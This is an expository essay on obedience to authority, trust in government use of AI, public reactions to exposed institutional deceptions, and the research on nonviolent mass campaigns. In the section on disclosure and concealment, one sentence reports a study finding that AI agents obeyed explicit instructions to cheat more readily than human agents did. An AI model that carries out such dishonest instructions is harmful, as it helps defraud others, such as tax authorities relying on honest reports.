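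Milgram thought that people who obeyed had stopped seeing themselves as responsible and had become instruments of the experimenter. Others think that participants obeyed because they believed in the research. In Burger's replication, nobody continued after hearing the last of the experimenter's four prompts, "You have no other choice, you must go on", which was the closest to a plain order. *Shock Treatment* describes a restaging in which actors immersed in their characters complied or resisted depending on whether they identified more with the experimenter or with the learner. In *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality*, participants who had experienced harassment from the woman's position gave fewer shocks in a later Milgram scenario than those who had been placed among the harassers.

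Identification can also help people resist together. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* discusses the BBC Prison Study, which randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners. The prisoners came to identify with each other, successfully challenged the guards and set up a more equal system. Later, some participants became dissatisfied with it and planned a harsher hierarchy than the first one. A strong group may therefore be as useful for restoring an authority as for overthrowing it.

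All these participants could go home that evening, whereas a soldier who refuses to shoot may face a court martial. That penalty probably makes him less likely to refuse than Milgram's volunteers were. He also usually knows his comrades well, which could make him more or less likely to refuse.

### Orders from machines

In two experiments, robots gave people orders. Cormier and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, had either a person or a small humanoid robot tell participants in Canada to rename computer files by hand, an extremely boring task, and urge them to continue when they protested. Of those instructed by the person, 86% were still working at the end, compared with 46% of those instructed by the robot. The study had only 27 participants. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to Robot*, used a shortened version of Milgram's procedure in Poland, and 90%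 of participants obeyed to the end whether the experimenter was a human or a robot. In both experiments, a university had put the robot in charge, so participants may have been obeying the university.

Most of the AI that governments use is software that scores applications, selects tax returns for audit or advises officials. It doesn't give people orders, and they may not know that it played a part. Researchers have mainly asked people how legitimate or fair decisions made this way seem. In an early German survey experiment on who should decide the European Union's budget (Starke and Lünich, 2020), participants rated decisions by AI alone as the least legitimate. They rated the process and the results about as highly when politicians decided with advice from AI as when politicians decided without it, although they thought the existing arrangement gave citizens the most say.

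People show a similar preference for human judges. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that Americans considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge, but that the gap narrowed if the AI held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2024 American study in which participants generally preferred human judges. Members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did, perhaps because they expect less fairness from human judges.

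Offering an appeal can also make an algorithmic decision seem more legitimate, at least when the outcome is bad for the person affected. Martin and Waldman found this in an early experiment on decisions by companies, but most of the benefit disappeared if the algorithm had used a morally dubious factor such as race. Notices and impact statements did not generally make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate.

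Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked more than 3,000 people in Britain and the United States how much accuracy they would give up for faster welfare decisions by AI. Benefit claimants were less willing to accept AI than non-claimants, who overestimated claimants' willingness even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A government that relied on average national opinion could therefore introduce a system with broad public support and still meet resistance from claimants.

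### Disclosure and concealment

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that he had used AI for his work. The participants judged professors, managers and other professionals, mostly outside government. Those who admitted using AI were trusted less than those who said nothing, but more than those whom somebody else exposed. An official who expects nobody to find out therefore has a reason to hide his use of AI, though hiding it will do more damage if he is discovered.

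*What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) asked a sample of Americans to judge 100 uses of AI, including setting criminal sentences without human review, questioning suspects and deciding asylum cases. Five qualities explained most of the differences in acceptability: how risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural a use seemed, and whether it made anyone less accountable. A government could therefore be completely open about using an AI judge and still face opposition because nobody would answer for its mistakes.

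People may also use machines to evade their own obligations. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the result they reported for a die roll. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves. When they could hand the reporting to a machine by choosing a general goal, anywhere from accuracy to profit, only 12–16% asked for complete honesty. Participants didn't have to tell the machine to lie, which may have made cheating easier on the conscience. AI agents were also more likely than human agents to obey explicit instructions to cheat. These results should concern a tax authority that relies on honest returns, though a taxpayer who might face an audit has more to lose than someone rolling a die.

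### Stated acceptance and actual refusal

Public acceptance of AI decisions has fallen in Switzerland. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two representative surveys of about 1,500 people each, one from before the launch of ChatGPT and one from after. The researchers asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make decisions about loans, hiring, medical diagnosis, prisoner release and other matters. The share of answers that called this "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%. The surveys asked about current AI and its obvious further developments, not distant superhuman machines. Much else happened between the two surveys, so ChatGPT may not be the only cause.

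These answers don't measure how many people would refuse to comply. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites, 56% of Americans found it unacceptable to use automated risk scores for people up for parole. Parole boards have used such scores for years. A prisoner who objects to his score cannot take his case to a different parole board, and most of the survey's respondents will never go before one.

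*Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* notes that people who are forced to follow a measure they disagree with may become angrier with their government. Researchers could miss that anger if they asked only whether people would comply, or mistake it for a coming revolt if they asked only whether people agreed. In a better experiment on benefits and tax, researchers would put a real payment at stake, tell some participants that AI had made the decision, and count how many appealed, gave false information or stopped responding.

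Milgram collected the clearest evidence of how wrong such predictions can be. He described his experiment to 110 psychiatrists, students and other adults, and asked how far they would go. All of them said they would refuse before the end.

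## What people did after a deception was exposed

Milgram's respondents were wrong about obeying orders, and people may be just as wrong about what they would do if they caught an institution lying, so it is safer to look at what they did after real exposures. Researchers cannot reveal a scandal to a random half of a country. Instead, they use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares a group the news should have affected more with one it should have affected less and checks whether the two diverged after the news broke. If clinic visits fall by 10% in one region and by 4% in another that had less reason to care, the estimated effect is a fall of 6 percentage points. The method works only if both regions would have changed by the same amount without the news, and most disputes about the studies below concern that assumption.

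### The Tuskegee syphilis study

From 1932, the United States Public Health Service followed about 600 poor black men around Tuskegee, in Macon County, Alabama, to study the effects of untreated syphilis. About two-thirds had the disease. Doctors told them they had "bad blood", gave them hot meals and check-ups, and let most of them believe they were being treated. The doctors withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s, though some of the men did receive it, according to *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis* (White, 2020). *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005) reports that by the end of the study, syphilis had directly killed 28 of the men and 40 of the participants' wives had caught it.

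The study was never secret from the medical profession. The researchers published updates in a medical journal, according to *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*. The public learned of it only in 1972, when Associated Press journalist Jean Heller reported on it, and the study stopped that year.

*Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (Alsan and Wanamaker, 2016) examines whether the news kept other black men away from doctors. Alsan and Wanamaker expected the effect to be largest among the men most like the victims, so they combined three comparisons: before and after 1972, black men against white men or black women, and places near Tuskegee against places further away. They used health interviews from 1969 to 1977 and death records from 1968 to 1987, for people aged 45 to 74. The table gives their main estimates, with 95% confidence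 intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Change for black men after 1972, per 1,000 km closer to Tuskegee | Compared with white men | Compared with black women |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts with a doctor per year | −1.9 (−2.7 to −1.1) | −1.4 (−2.3 to −0.5) |
| Chance of a hospital admission in a year, in percentage points | −2.5 (−4.5 to −0.5) | −1.7 (−3.3 to −0.1) |
| Death rate from chronic disease | +7% (+3% to +11%) | +11% (+7% to +16%) |

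These men had averaged 4.2 contacts with a doctor per year before the disclosure, so the fall was large. Those admitted to hospital stayed longer, which suggests they arrived sicker. Alsan and Wanamaker calculated that the disclosure reduced black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35% of the 1980 gap between black and white men.

The fall in doctor visits came almost entirely from men with less schooling, who had more in common with the sharecroppers in the study. Black veterans, who had already dealt with military doctors, cut their visits less than other black men. Black women did not cut theirs, and black men near Tuskegee became slightly more likely to visit a dentist. This suggests that the men were avoiding care that resembled the Tuskegee study, rather than losing access to care in general.

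The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* objects to the geographic evidence, arguing that a circle drawn around Macon County covers almost exactly the Deep South, where black men's health could have worsened for many other reasons. It also argues that black men and women probably shared their fears with each other. Alsan and Wanamaker could partly answer the first objection, because their estimate for deaths was slightly larger when they looked only at the South. But within the South, their estimate for doctor visits ranged from about 4.7 fewer a year to 1.0 more, a range that includes no effect.

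They also repeated the analysis of doctor visits, measuring distance from the centre of each other state in turn instead of from Tuskegee. About 8% of these arbitrary starting points produced a stronger result. An effect this large could arise by chance about one time in twelve, so the evidence is weaker than the confidence intervals in the table suggest.

The estimate for deaths is harder to believe. Alsan and Wanamaker cite research in which a new community health centre reduced adult deaths by up to 2%. They estimate that being about 800 kilometres closer to Tuskegee raised black men's death rate by 3% to 7%. A news story would then have raised deaths by more than a new health centre reduced them. Kaestner (2024), in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, re-examined the data and concluded that the original analysis used faulty methods and gave no credible evidence of a rise in deaths. Some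 men may plausibly still have seen doctors less often, but the 1.4-year figure is too uncertain to rely on.

The effect may have lasted for decades. *The Lasting Impact of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) found that African Americans near Tuskegee were more hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines than those further away. According to the University of Georgia's *Study underlines role of past injustices in medical mistrust*, the researchers found no such pattern around Tulsa, Oklahoma, where a white mob massacred black residents in 1921. They argued that Tuskegee mattered because federal health agencies were involved both there and in the vaccination campaign. If so, people distrusted the institutions behind the deception and were not reacting to racial injustice in general. But Tulsa differs from Tuskegee in many other ways, including how long ago the massacre happened.

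Tuskegee seems to have had much less effect on whether black Americans take part in medical research. Claudio (2007), in *Environmental Justice*, describes a survey that measured willingness to take part separately from fear of being used as "guinea pigs". Black respondents were more afraid than white ones but about as willing. Stated willingness is weak evidence, but in 2005 David Wendler and colleagues examined 20 studies that had recorded who actually agreed to take part, and found that consent rates differed very little by race. These studies had no figures from before 1972, so the disclosure may have reduced participation, but the findings contradict the common claim that it left black Americans unwilling to volunteer.

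### The sham vaccinations in Pakistan

In 2011, the CIA was trying to confirm that Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the town, hoping to get DNA from the children in the house. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and in July the press revealed the campaign's purpose.

The Taliban had been telling Pakistanis since the early 2000s that vaccines were a Western plot. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann explained in a Cato Institute article that the exposure made these claims more credible, because Pakistani doctors had taken part in espionage. The Taliban used the exposure in a new campaign against vaccines and the people who gave them.

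*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) used household surveys to compare children born before and after the deception was exposed. It also compared districts by their support for Islamist parties, on the assumption that parents in strongly Islamist districts were more likely to believe the Taliban. Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts with strong Islamist support relative to those with weak support. An earlier version put the fall at 12% to 20% for each standard deviation of Islamist support. The two results are compatible if the districts in the later comparison were about two standard deviations apart.

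The method only measures differences between districts in how far vaccination fell. If parents all over Pakistan became warier, the true fall was larger than the estimate. The main problem is that the estimate may overstate the loss of trust, because vaccinators may also have stopped coming to the most Islamist districts. Taliban commanders banned polio vaccination in parts of the north-west in 2012, and gunmen began killing polio workers that December. Children could have missed doses for this reason even if their parents had not lost trust, and the figures would look the same.

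Vaccination fell further for girls than for boys (Medical Xpress, 2021), which suggests that parents' choices did matter. When a vaccinator stops visiting a village, both girls and boys miss out, but parents can choose to vaccinate only their sons. They might also have made that choice because clinics had become dangerous or hard to reach, so the difference doesn't prove that they distrusted the vaccines.

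The case also shows how much a reaction can depend on people who have a reason to encourage it. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann argued that groups intent on spreading mistrust can magnify the doubts such an event creates. Their study cannot separate the effect of the CIA's deception from that of the Taliban's propaganda about it. Without the propaganda, many parents might never have connected the hunt for bin Laden with their children's polio drops.

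### Dominic Cummings and the lockdown

*The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) studied a scandal with much lower stakes. On 22 May 2020, two British newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's senior aide, had broken lockdown rules by travelling 420 km to his family's estate with his child and his wife, who had suspected COVID-19. He kept his job. The researchers were already running a survey that let them track people's confidence in the government from day to day. It collected more than 220,000 responses from over 40,000 people between 24 April and 11 June.

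Confidence in government fell suddenly in England after the news. According to Civil Service World, it did not fall similarly in Scotland and Wales, so the researchers blamed the scandal. People there were rating their own devolved governments, which had separate leaders and made their own lockdown rules. The comparison therefore controls for anything that reduced confidence in every government at once, such as news about the virus, but not for a blunder by ministers in London in the same week.

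Chance is unlikely to explain the drop in so large a survey, but the respondents were volunteers and may have followed politics more closely than most people. Some decline was likely anyway. Boehm et al. (2023), in *Public trust in the government*, note that trust often rises at the start of a crisis before following a typical course. In England it had already dropped after 10 May, when the government announced its reopening plans. However, Fancourt, quoted in JOE (2020), said confidence had stabilised and even risen slightly over the following fortnight before it fell again. A slow return to normal does not explain why it fell again on those particular days.

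It is less clear whether people's behaviour changed. Civil Service World reports that people were already following the rules less strictly and that this decline grew in the weeks after the scandal. But England relaxed several restrictions on 1 June, so people had other reasons to go out. The data end 20 days after the story broke, so they cannot support the claim in The Independent that trust "never recovered".

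Cummings had concealed his trip, but people may have been angrier about the unfairness of his going unpunished. One academic told the Science Media Centre (2020) that the lack of sanctions may have added to a sense of "one law for them". Other prominent rule-breakers, including Scotland's chief medical officer, had resigned within days, and their cases did less damage. That supports the unfairness explanation, though none of them was as close to the prime minister as Cummings.

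### False news in East Germany

In the summer and autumn of 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans left for the West through Hungary and Czechoslovakia. The official media treated the exodus as a Western plot. In September, the party newspaper *Neues Deutschland* printed an interview with a railway cook who claimed that a stranger in Budapest had drugged him with a menthol cigarette and smuggled him to the West. East Germans had known for decades that the party controlled the news, but most could now see film of the refugees on West German television and compare it with the official story.

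Gläßel and Paula (2020), in *Sometimes less is more*, matched East German television's weekly audience surveys with daily West German news reports. They found that viewers disapproved of the censored coverage when conflicting Western reports let them detect the misinformation. The comparison group was viewers who could not make this check. Many of them lived around Dresden, which other East Germans called the "valley of the clueless" because the Western signal was too weak to receive there.

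This case comes closer than the others to measuring a reaction to a lie, because the false reports took no money from viewers and did them no physical harm, although the emigration crisis itself affected almost everybody. The main difficulty is that Western television also showed East Germans how many people were leaving, which could have made them angry at their government even if its own news had been accurate. A second difficulty is that if people became less afraid of criticising state television as the autumn went on, the surveys would show disapproval rising even if opinions had not changed.

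The disapproval didn't necessarily lead to protest. In a 2015 study, Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Holger Kern compared protests in East German areas with and without Western television and found no evidence that access increased protest. Some of the most violent clashes of early October 1989 took place in Dresden, where most people couldn't receive Western television. Crowds there fought the police around the railway station as trains carrying refugees passed through. Western television may even have helped the government for years. In an earlier study, Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that East Germans who could watch it were more satisfied with life under communism, probably because they enjoyed the entertainment.

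Gläßel and Paula also drew a lesson for democracies. When serious news organisations hold back a story they cannot verify, opponents can call this censorship. If the public believes the accusation, an honest institution may lose as much trust as one that lied.

### Refusal without a deception

People can refuse to cooperate with an institution that has told them exactly what it intends to do. Margaret Thatcher's government announced years in advance that it would replace local property taxes with a flat charge on almost every adult, officially called the Community Charge but commonly known as the poll tax. Within any one council area, a millionaire would owe the same as a shop assistant, although the poorest would get a reduction. The tax reached England and Wales in 1990, and millions of people paid late or not at all. Thatcher resigned that November, and a new tax based on property values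 replaced the poll tax in 1993.

In *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, Besley, Jensen and Persson (2023) used council records to study evasion during and after the poll tax. In their model, people have individual motives for paying, such as fear of a penalty or a belief that the tax is fair, and a social motive, which is concern about what others will think of them if they don't. An unfair tax weakens the individual motives first. As more people stop paying, non-payment becomes less shameful, so more people join them. The social motive recovers only gradually after the tax ends, so evasion should outlast the grievance that started it. They found that the evidence fitted these predictions.

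A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose 3% of a council's tax normally goes unpaid, and each year's figure is 0.9 points plus 70% of the previous year's, so it stays at 3% without a shock. An unpopular tax then adds 4 points a year for three years, and evasion rises to 7%, 9.8% and 11.8%. The council repeals the tax, but evasion is still 9.1% a year later and 4.5% after five years, even though nobody has any new reason to object.

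The first rise in evasion is a poor measure of moral outrage, because the poll tax was also much harder to collect. Councils had previously taxed homes, which stay in one place, but now had to find every adult, including students and lodgers who had never paid local tax before. The later evasion is better evidence of a change in norms, since councils were by then taxing homes again, but non-payment may have persisted in some places because residents were poor or the council was badly run. An earlier version of the paper, by Persson, Besley and Jensen, addressed differences in enforcement by looking at very close council elections. Councils under a single party pursued non-payers more vigorously, and close elections sometimes gave one party control almost by luck.

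The poll tax shows that perceived unfairness can produce mass refusal without any deception, and that the refusal can last for years. This makes it harder to tell how much the deception itself mattered in the other cases. The Public Health Service lied to the men at Tuskegee, but it also let them die of a curable disease, and it chose them because they were black and poor. If it had announced all of this in 1932, black Americans would still have had good reason to avoid its doctors. But the lie kept the men in the study for forty years and taught other patients that a doctor could seem to be treating them when he was not. That gave patients reason to doubt all doctors, whereas people who object to an openly unfair tax know which bill to refuse.

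### Who paid for the withdrawal

In England, people lost confidence in the government whose adviser had broken the rules, but confidence in the Scottish and Welsh governments was not damaged. Distrust spread much further in Alabama and Pakistan, where Black men avoided private doctors who had nothing to do with the Tuskegee study and Pakistani parents refused vaccines that their own health service provided. Both groups had little or nothing to withhold from the institution that had deceived them, because the Public Health Service had already ended its study and the CIA had never needed Pakistani children to be immunised.

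By withdrawing, they therefore mostly harmed themselves and their families. A man who stopped seeing a doctor risked leaving high blood pressure or cancer untreated. In Pakistan, the risk was to children, especially girls, who had no say in the decision. People who did not pay the poll tax, by contrast, kept their money, at least until the council took them to court, and councils raised the charge for everyone else to cover what they expected to lose. However, some people stayed off the electoral register to avoid the tax and so could not vote.

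People may do very little when withdrawing would mean giving up something they use every day. In March 2013, the American director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told a Senate committee that the National Security Agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later, documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden showed that it was collecting their telephone records in bulk. Sören Preibusch of Microsoft Research found that internet users' interest in protecting their privacy rose only briefly afterward. Few people were likely to give up their telephones over it, and most could not tell whether the agency had ever looked at their calls. Researchers and journals tend to prefer scandals that changed something, so published studies probably exaggerate how often exposure leads people to withdraw.

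The CIA eventually changed its policy, though Pakistani parents had no way to force it to. In January 2013, the deans of a dozen American schools of public health wrote to President Barack Obama to protest that the sham campaign had endangered vaccination programmes. The White House replied in May 2014 that the agency would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover. The deans were the kind of link to people in power that Johan Galtung described in his "chain of nonviolence".

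## Campaigns of mass non-cooperation: success rates, defections and leverage

Unlike the Pakistani parents who refused vaccines, people trying to bring down their own government can usually withhold something it needs, such as their taxes or their work, and its soldiers may be their relatives. Political scientists have collected data on hundreds of such attempts to find out how often they succeed and why.

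### What the data count

Most of this research relies on the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes data (NAVCO), which the American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan began compiling in 2006. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes their rules. They included only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants and a "maximalist" goal, which in practice meant overthrowing a government, driving out a foreign army or winning independence for a territory. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its goal within a year of its largest mobilisation and without material aid from abroad. India's struggle for independence therefore counts as only a partial success, because the British took more than a year to leave. The American civil rights movement isn't in the data because it sought equal rights under the existing government.

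Chenoweth and Stephan classified each campaign as nonviolent or violent by its main method, so a campaign counted as nonviolent may have included some rioting. The first version of their dataset covered 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. The latest covers 627 mobilisations up to 2021, according to the Ash Center's *Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) Data Project*.

These rules exclude most ordinary non-cooperation, such as the refusal to pay the British poll tax. NAVCO covers campaigns with a harder aim, removing rulers who want to stay.

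### Nonviolent and violent campaigns compared

Stephan and Chenoweth (2009) reported in *Why Civil Resistance Works* that 53% of nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. Among campaigns that faced a crackdown, the nonviolent ones were six times as likely to succeed. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) explained the difference mainly by participation in their book of the same title. Joining a march takes less training and fewer moral compromises than joining an armed group, so nonviolent campaigns attract more people. Larger campaigns disrupt more of ordinary life and are more likely to win over the ruler's supporters, including soldiers.

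The comparison doesn't prove that a violent campaign would have done better by staying peaceful, because people may take up arms when they have no other hope. A forum discussion, *Civil resistance and the 3.5% rule*, gives an example in which causes have chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and only those with a chance below 10% turn to violence, which triples their chance. On average, nonviolent campaigns then succeed 55% of the time and violent ones 15%, although violence raised the chances of every campaign that used it.

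Chenoweth and Stephan tried to address this problem with instrumental variables. The method requires a variable that influences whether a campaign is violent but has no other effect on whether it succeeds. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, objected that their instruments included how democratic and how powerful the state was. Both could easily affect the outcome directly, which is why the book's main models include them.

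Dworschak also re-ran those eight models, which adjust for other differences between campaigns. He got the same estimates, but in three of the models the effect of nonviolence was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The book had printed those three results with its highest mark of statistical significance, which, according to a footnote, referred to nonviolence and the number of participants taken together.

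The fullest model that still showed an effect used only 134 of the 323 campaigns, because the others had missing data, and the effect was significant only at the 10% level. Dworschak suspected that the dataset also left out some failed nonviolent campaigns, since a failed war gets more attention than a failed protest. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq had already listed 13 missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the first version of the dataset had missed some cases but replied that Lehoucq may have applied different criteria.

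To test how much such gaps matter, Dworschak estimated the missing data for 28 failed nonviolent campaigns that the model had left out, then added a few of them to the model at random, 10,000 times. In most of these simulations, adding a single failure made the effect insignificant even at the 10% level.

That result is fragile, but the simple comparison of success rates is much less so. The nonviolent success rate would fall from 53% to 26% only if researchers had missed about as many failed nonviolent campaigns as the total number of nonviolent campaigns they recorded. The models may also adjust for too much. They control for the number of participants, which removes part of the effect of nonviolence if it works by attracting participants. Dworschak found that the estimate was larger and less sensitive to missing failures without this control, though other unmeasured differences between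 campaigns could still explain it.

The political scientist Alexei Anisin objected to classifying campaigns as either violent or nonviolent. According to the encyclopedia article *3.5% rule*, he argues that NAVCO omits failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions, and ignores the sticks, stones and burning cars that helped some revolutions succeed. In *Reinforcing Criticisms of Civil Resistance* (2021), he argued that researchers should study such "unarmed violence" as a separate category. If stone-throwing helped some "nonviolent" campaigns to win, the data overstate the success of peaceful methods. *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, which introduces a later version of the data, finds that incidental violence has become more common in recent campaigns, so the objection matters more for them.

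In their reply to Anisin, *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, Monika Onken, Dalilah Shemia-Goeke and Brian Martin stress another of the book's findings, that nonviolent campaigns succeeded as often against more repressive regimes as against less repressive ones. This fits Ralph Summy's view that success depends on whether the ruler needs the resisters. But the finding comes from the same data, so it has the same weaknesses.

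The dispute continues. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, concluded that the book had misreported some results in its own favour and that modest changes to the models undid others, but added that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan had issued a new erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables that April. In August they defended their conclusion in a working paper, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong", listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*. Another recent study, led by Ilker Kalin, found that nonviolent movements win faster and more often, according to Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026).

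The evidence therefore supports the claim that governments have often fallen to mostly unarmed campaigns, but it is too weak to show that choosing nonviolence doubles a movement's chances. The theory that rulers depend on the ruled depends only on the first claim, so it could still be true even if armed revolts worked equally well.

### The 3.5% figure

In a talk two years after the book, Chenoweth said that no government had withstood a campaign in which 3.5% of its population took part at the peak. This became known as the 3.5% rule. Activists in the United States, where 3.5% is nearly 12 million people, have often treated the figure as a target.

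Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, warned against treating participation by 3.5% of the population as a guarantee of success. The figure describes past movements, and a movement that reached it without building wider support could still lose. In Bahrain, a movement failed between 2011 and 2014 even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Reaching 3.5% is also not necessary, since most successful nonviolent movements never did. Momentum, organisation and leadership probably matter as much as size and often come first.

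The Center for American Progress names Brunei in 1962 as a second exception, though it is an awkward one because that revolt included armed rebels. British troops helped the ruler in Brunei, as Saudi troops did in Bahrain. Refusal by a large share of the population puts less pressure on a ruler who can bring in soldiers from abroad.

A more basic reason not to treat 3.5% as a tipping point is that many people will join a movement only once the government looks weak, so a huge crowd may be partly a sign that the government is already losing. If organisers bused in the same number of people against a secure government, the crowd's size would not be a sign of weakness.

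### Fewer successes since 2010

Campaigns of both kinds now fail more often than they did, as the available success rates show.

| Period | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2015 | about 50% | about 25% |
| The 1990s alone | 65% | not given |
| Since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful, but their advantage over violent ones has grown from about two to one in 1900–2015 to about four to one since 2010. The figures for 1900–2015 come from an article by Chenoweth in Diplomatic Courier, and those since 2010 come from Peace Magazine.

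Other estimates are bleaker. The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab estimates that governments have defeated about 90% of mass movements for democracy since 2010. NYU reports that the success rate of mass protests fell from two in three in the early 2000s to one in six by the early 2020s. These estimates cover different movements and years, so they can't be combined, but all of them suggest a large decline.

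Better recording of failed campaigns may explain some of the apparent decline. If historians missed many small failures in the 1950s, and phones and news sites now record almost all of them, the success rate would appear to fall even if nothing else had changed. But this could hardly explain the drop from 65% in the 1990s to about half that, because reporters covered the 1990s well.

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth attributes the fall in success rates to weaker movements and cleverer governments. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Movements have also come to rely on street protests, which are easy to organise online but may be easier for a government to wait out than a port strike. Governments have become better at controlling information, provoking protesters into violence and making protest a crime.

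Greater brutality explains less than one might expect. According to Peace Science Digest, governments used some form of lethal violence against 92% of nonviolent campaigns after 2007, compared with 80% between 1900 and 2006. But mass killings of nonviolent protesters became rarer over the same years. Chenoweth, who gives more weight to defections, told Harvard Magazine that soldiers and police now change sides less often.

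### Soldiers and police

In October 2000, Serbs from all over the country converged on Belgrade to force out President Slobodan Milošević, who had refused to accept defeat in an election. Police officers ignored an order to fire on the crowd. Some later told researchers and reporters that they had disobeyed because they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin there. Chenoweth interprets this as a sign that the officers had realised their future lay with the protesters, not with Milošević.

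Studies of other countries also find that defection matters a great deal. Sharon Erickson Nepstad's *Nonviolent Revolutions* (2011) compared three successful uprisings, in East Germany, Chile and the Philippines, with three failed ones, in China, Panama and Kenya. She concluded that the actions of the security forces affected the outcome more than anything else. Six cases are too few to rule out other explanations, but they include failures, which many accounts of people power leave out.

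A ruler can make defection less likely by choosing soldiers who have little in common with the public. Bahrain's population is mostly Shia, but its royal family filled the security forces with Sunnis, many of them recruited abroad. A policeman from Pakistan was unlikely to have relatives among the protesters. His job and his right to live in the country depended on the monarchy, so he had more to lose from its fall than a Serbian policeman did from the fall of Milošević. Other governments purge officers they distrust or train their men not to sympathise with protesters.

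It is hard to tell how far defections cause a government's fall, since many functionaries may defect because they expect the campaign to win, as in the regime-change model. Some of the police in Belgrade probably chose the side they expected to be in charge within days. Their choice still had consequences, because if they had fired, other officers would have had reason to think that Milošević might survive.

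Chenoweth has suggested that movements facing loyal soldiers should concentrate on less committed supporters of the regime, such as business leaders. A computer model that Chenoweth built with Andrew Hocking and Zoe Marks suggests that well-chosen targets can start a cascade of defections even when few people take part. Real movements would have to work out who was wavering, and such people have strong reasons to hide their doubts.

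### Workers who can stop the economy

A demonstration costs a government little money if the protesters go back to work afterwards. A strike that shuts a port or a power station costs it money every day, and inexperienced replacements may not be able to do the strikers' jobs.

Charles Butcher, John Gray and Liesel Mitchell found in *Striking It Free?* (2018) that nonviolent campaigns succeeded more often when trade unions took part. Unions already have members, money and experienced negotiators, whereas a movement that forms online has to find them during a crisis. In Tunisia, branches of the national union federation called regional general strikes in the last days before President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled in January 2011. However, union leaders may stay out of hopeless campaigns and join promising ones late, which would make union support look more powerful than it is.

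*Who Revolts?* (2019), by Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig, recorded which social groups dominated opposition movements worldwide in the twentieth century. Countries were more likely to become democratic after movements dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle classes than after those dominated by other groups, such as peasants or soldiers. The evidence was clearer for industrial workers. Adaner Usmani reached a similar conclusion in *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2018) without studying particular campaigns. He estimated ordinary people's "disruptive capacity" from how many worked in industries such as manufacturing, mining and transport, where a stoppage does the most damage. Countries where this capacity was high and landlords were weak tended to be more democratic.

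These two studies measure democracy rather than whether rulers fall, and countries with many factory workers differ from others in wealth, schooling and much else. Usmani tried to separate the effect of class power from that of income, but this is hard to do fully when industry produces both. Still, the studies agree well and the mechanism is easy to see, so strikes that stop steel production and rail freight probably do put more pressure on a ruler than demonstrations.

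Many protesters have no jobs, so they can't gain leverage by striking. Chenoweth and Cebul (2026), in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, put youth unemployment at about 20% in Nepal and 35% in Morocco, two of the countries where young people led large protests in 2025. Yet movements in which young people made up more than half of the front line were over twice as likely to succeed as those in which they made up less than a tenth. The movements with more young people in front also met harsher repression. Young people may help by bringing in others who do have something to withhold, such as parents with jobs or brothers in the army.

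Campaigns made up entirely of ethnic groups excluded from power succeed less often than those of privileged groups. This fits the idea that governments depend on people's cooperation, because a government may not need people it has kept out of the army, the ministries and the best jobs. Prejudice is another possible explanation, since other citizens may see the same march as more threatening when a minority organises it. Even so, excluded groups have done better with nonviolent methods than with violent ones.

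### Whether oil frees rulers from their citizens

A ruler who sells oil abroad may need few taxpayers and few factory workers. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy described the "rentier state", a government that lives on payments from abroad rather than on its own people's production. His main example was Iran.

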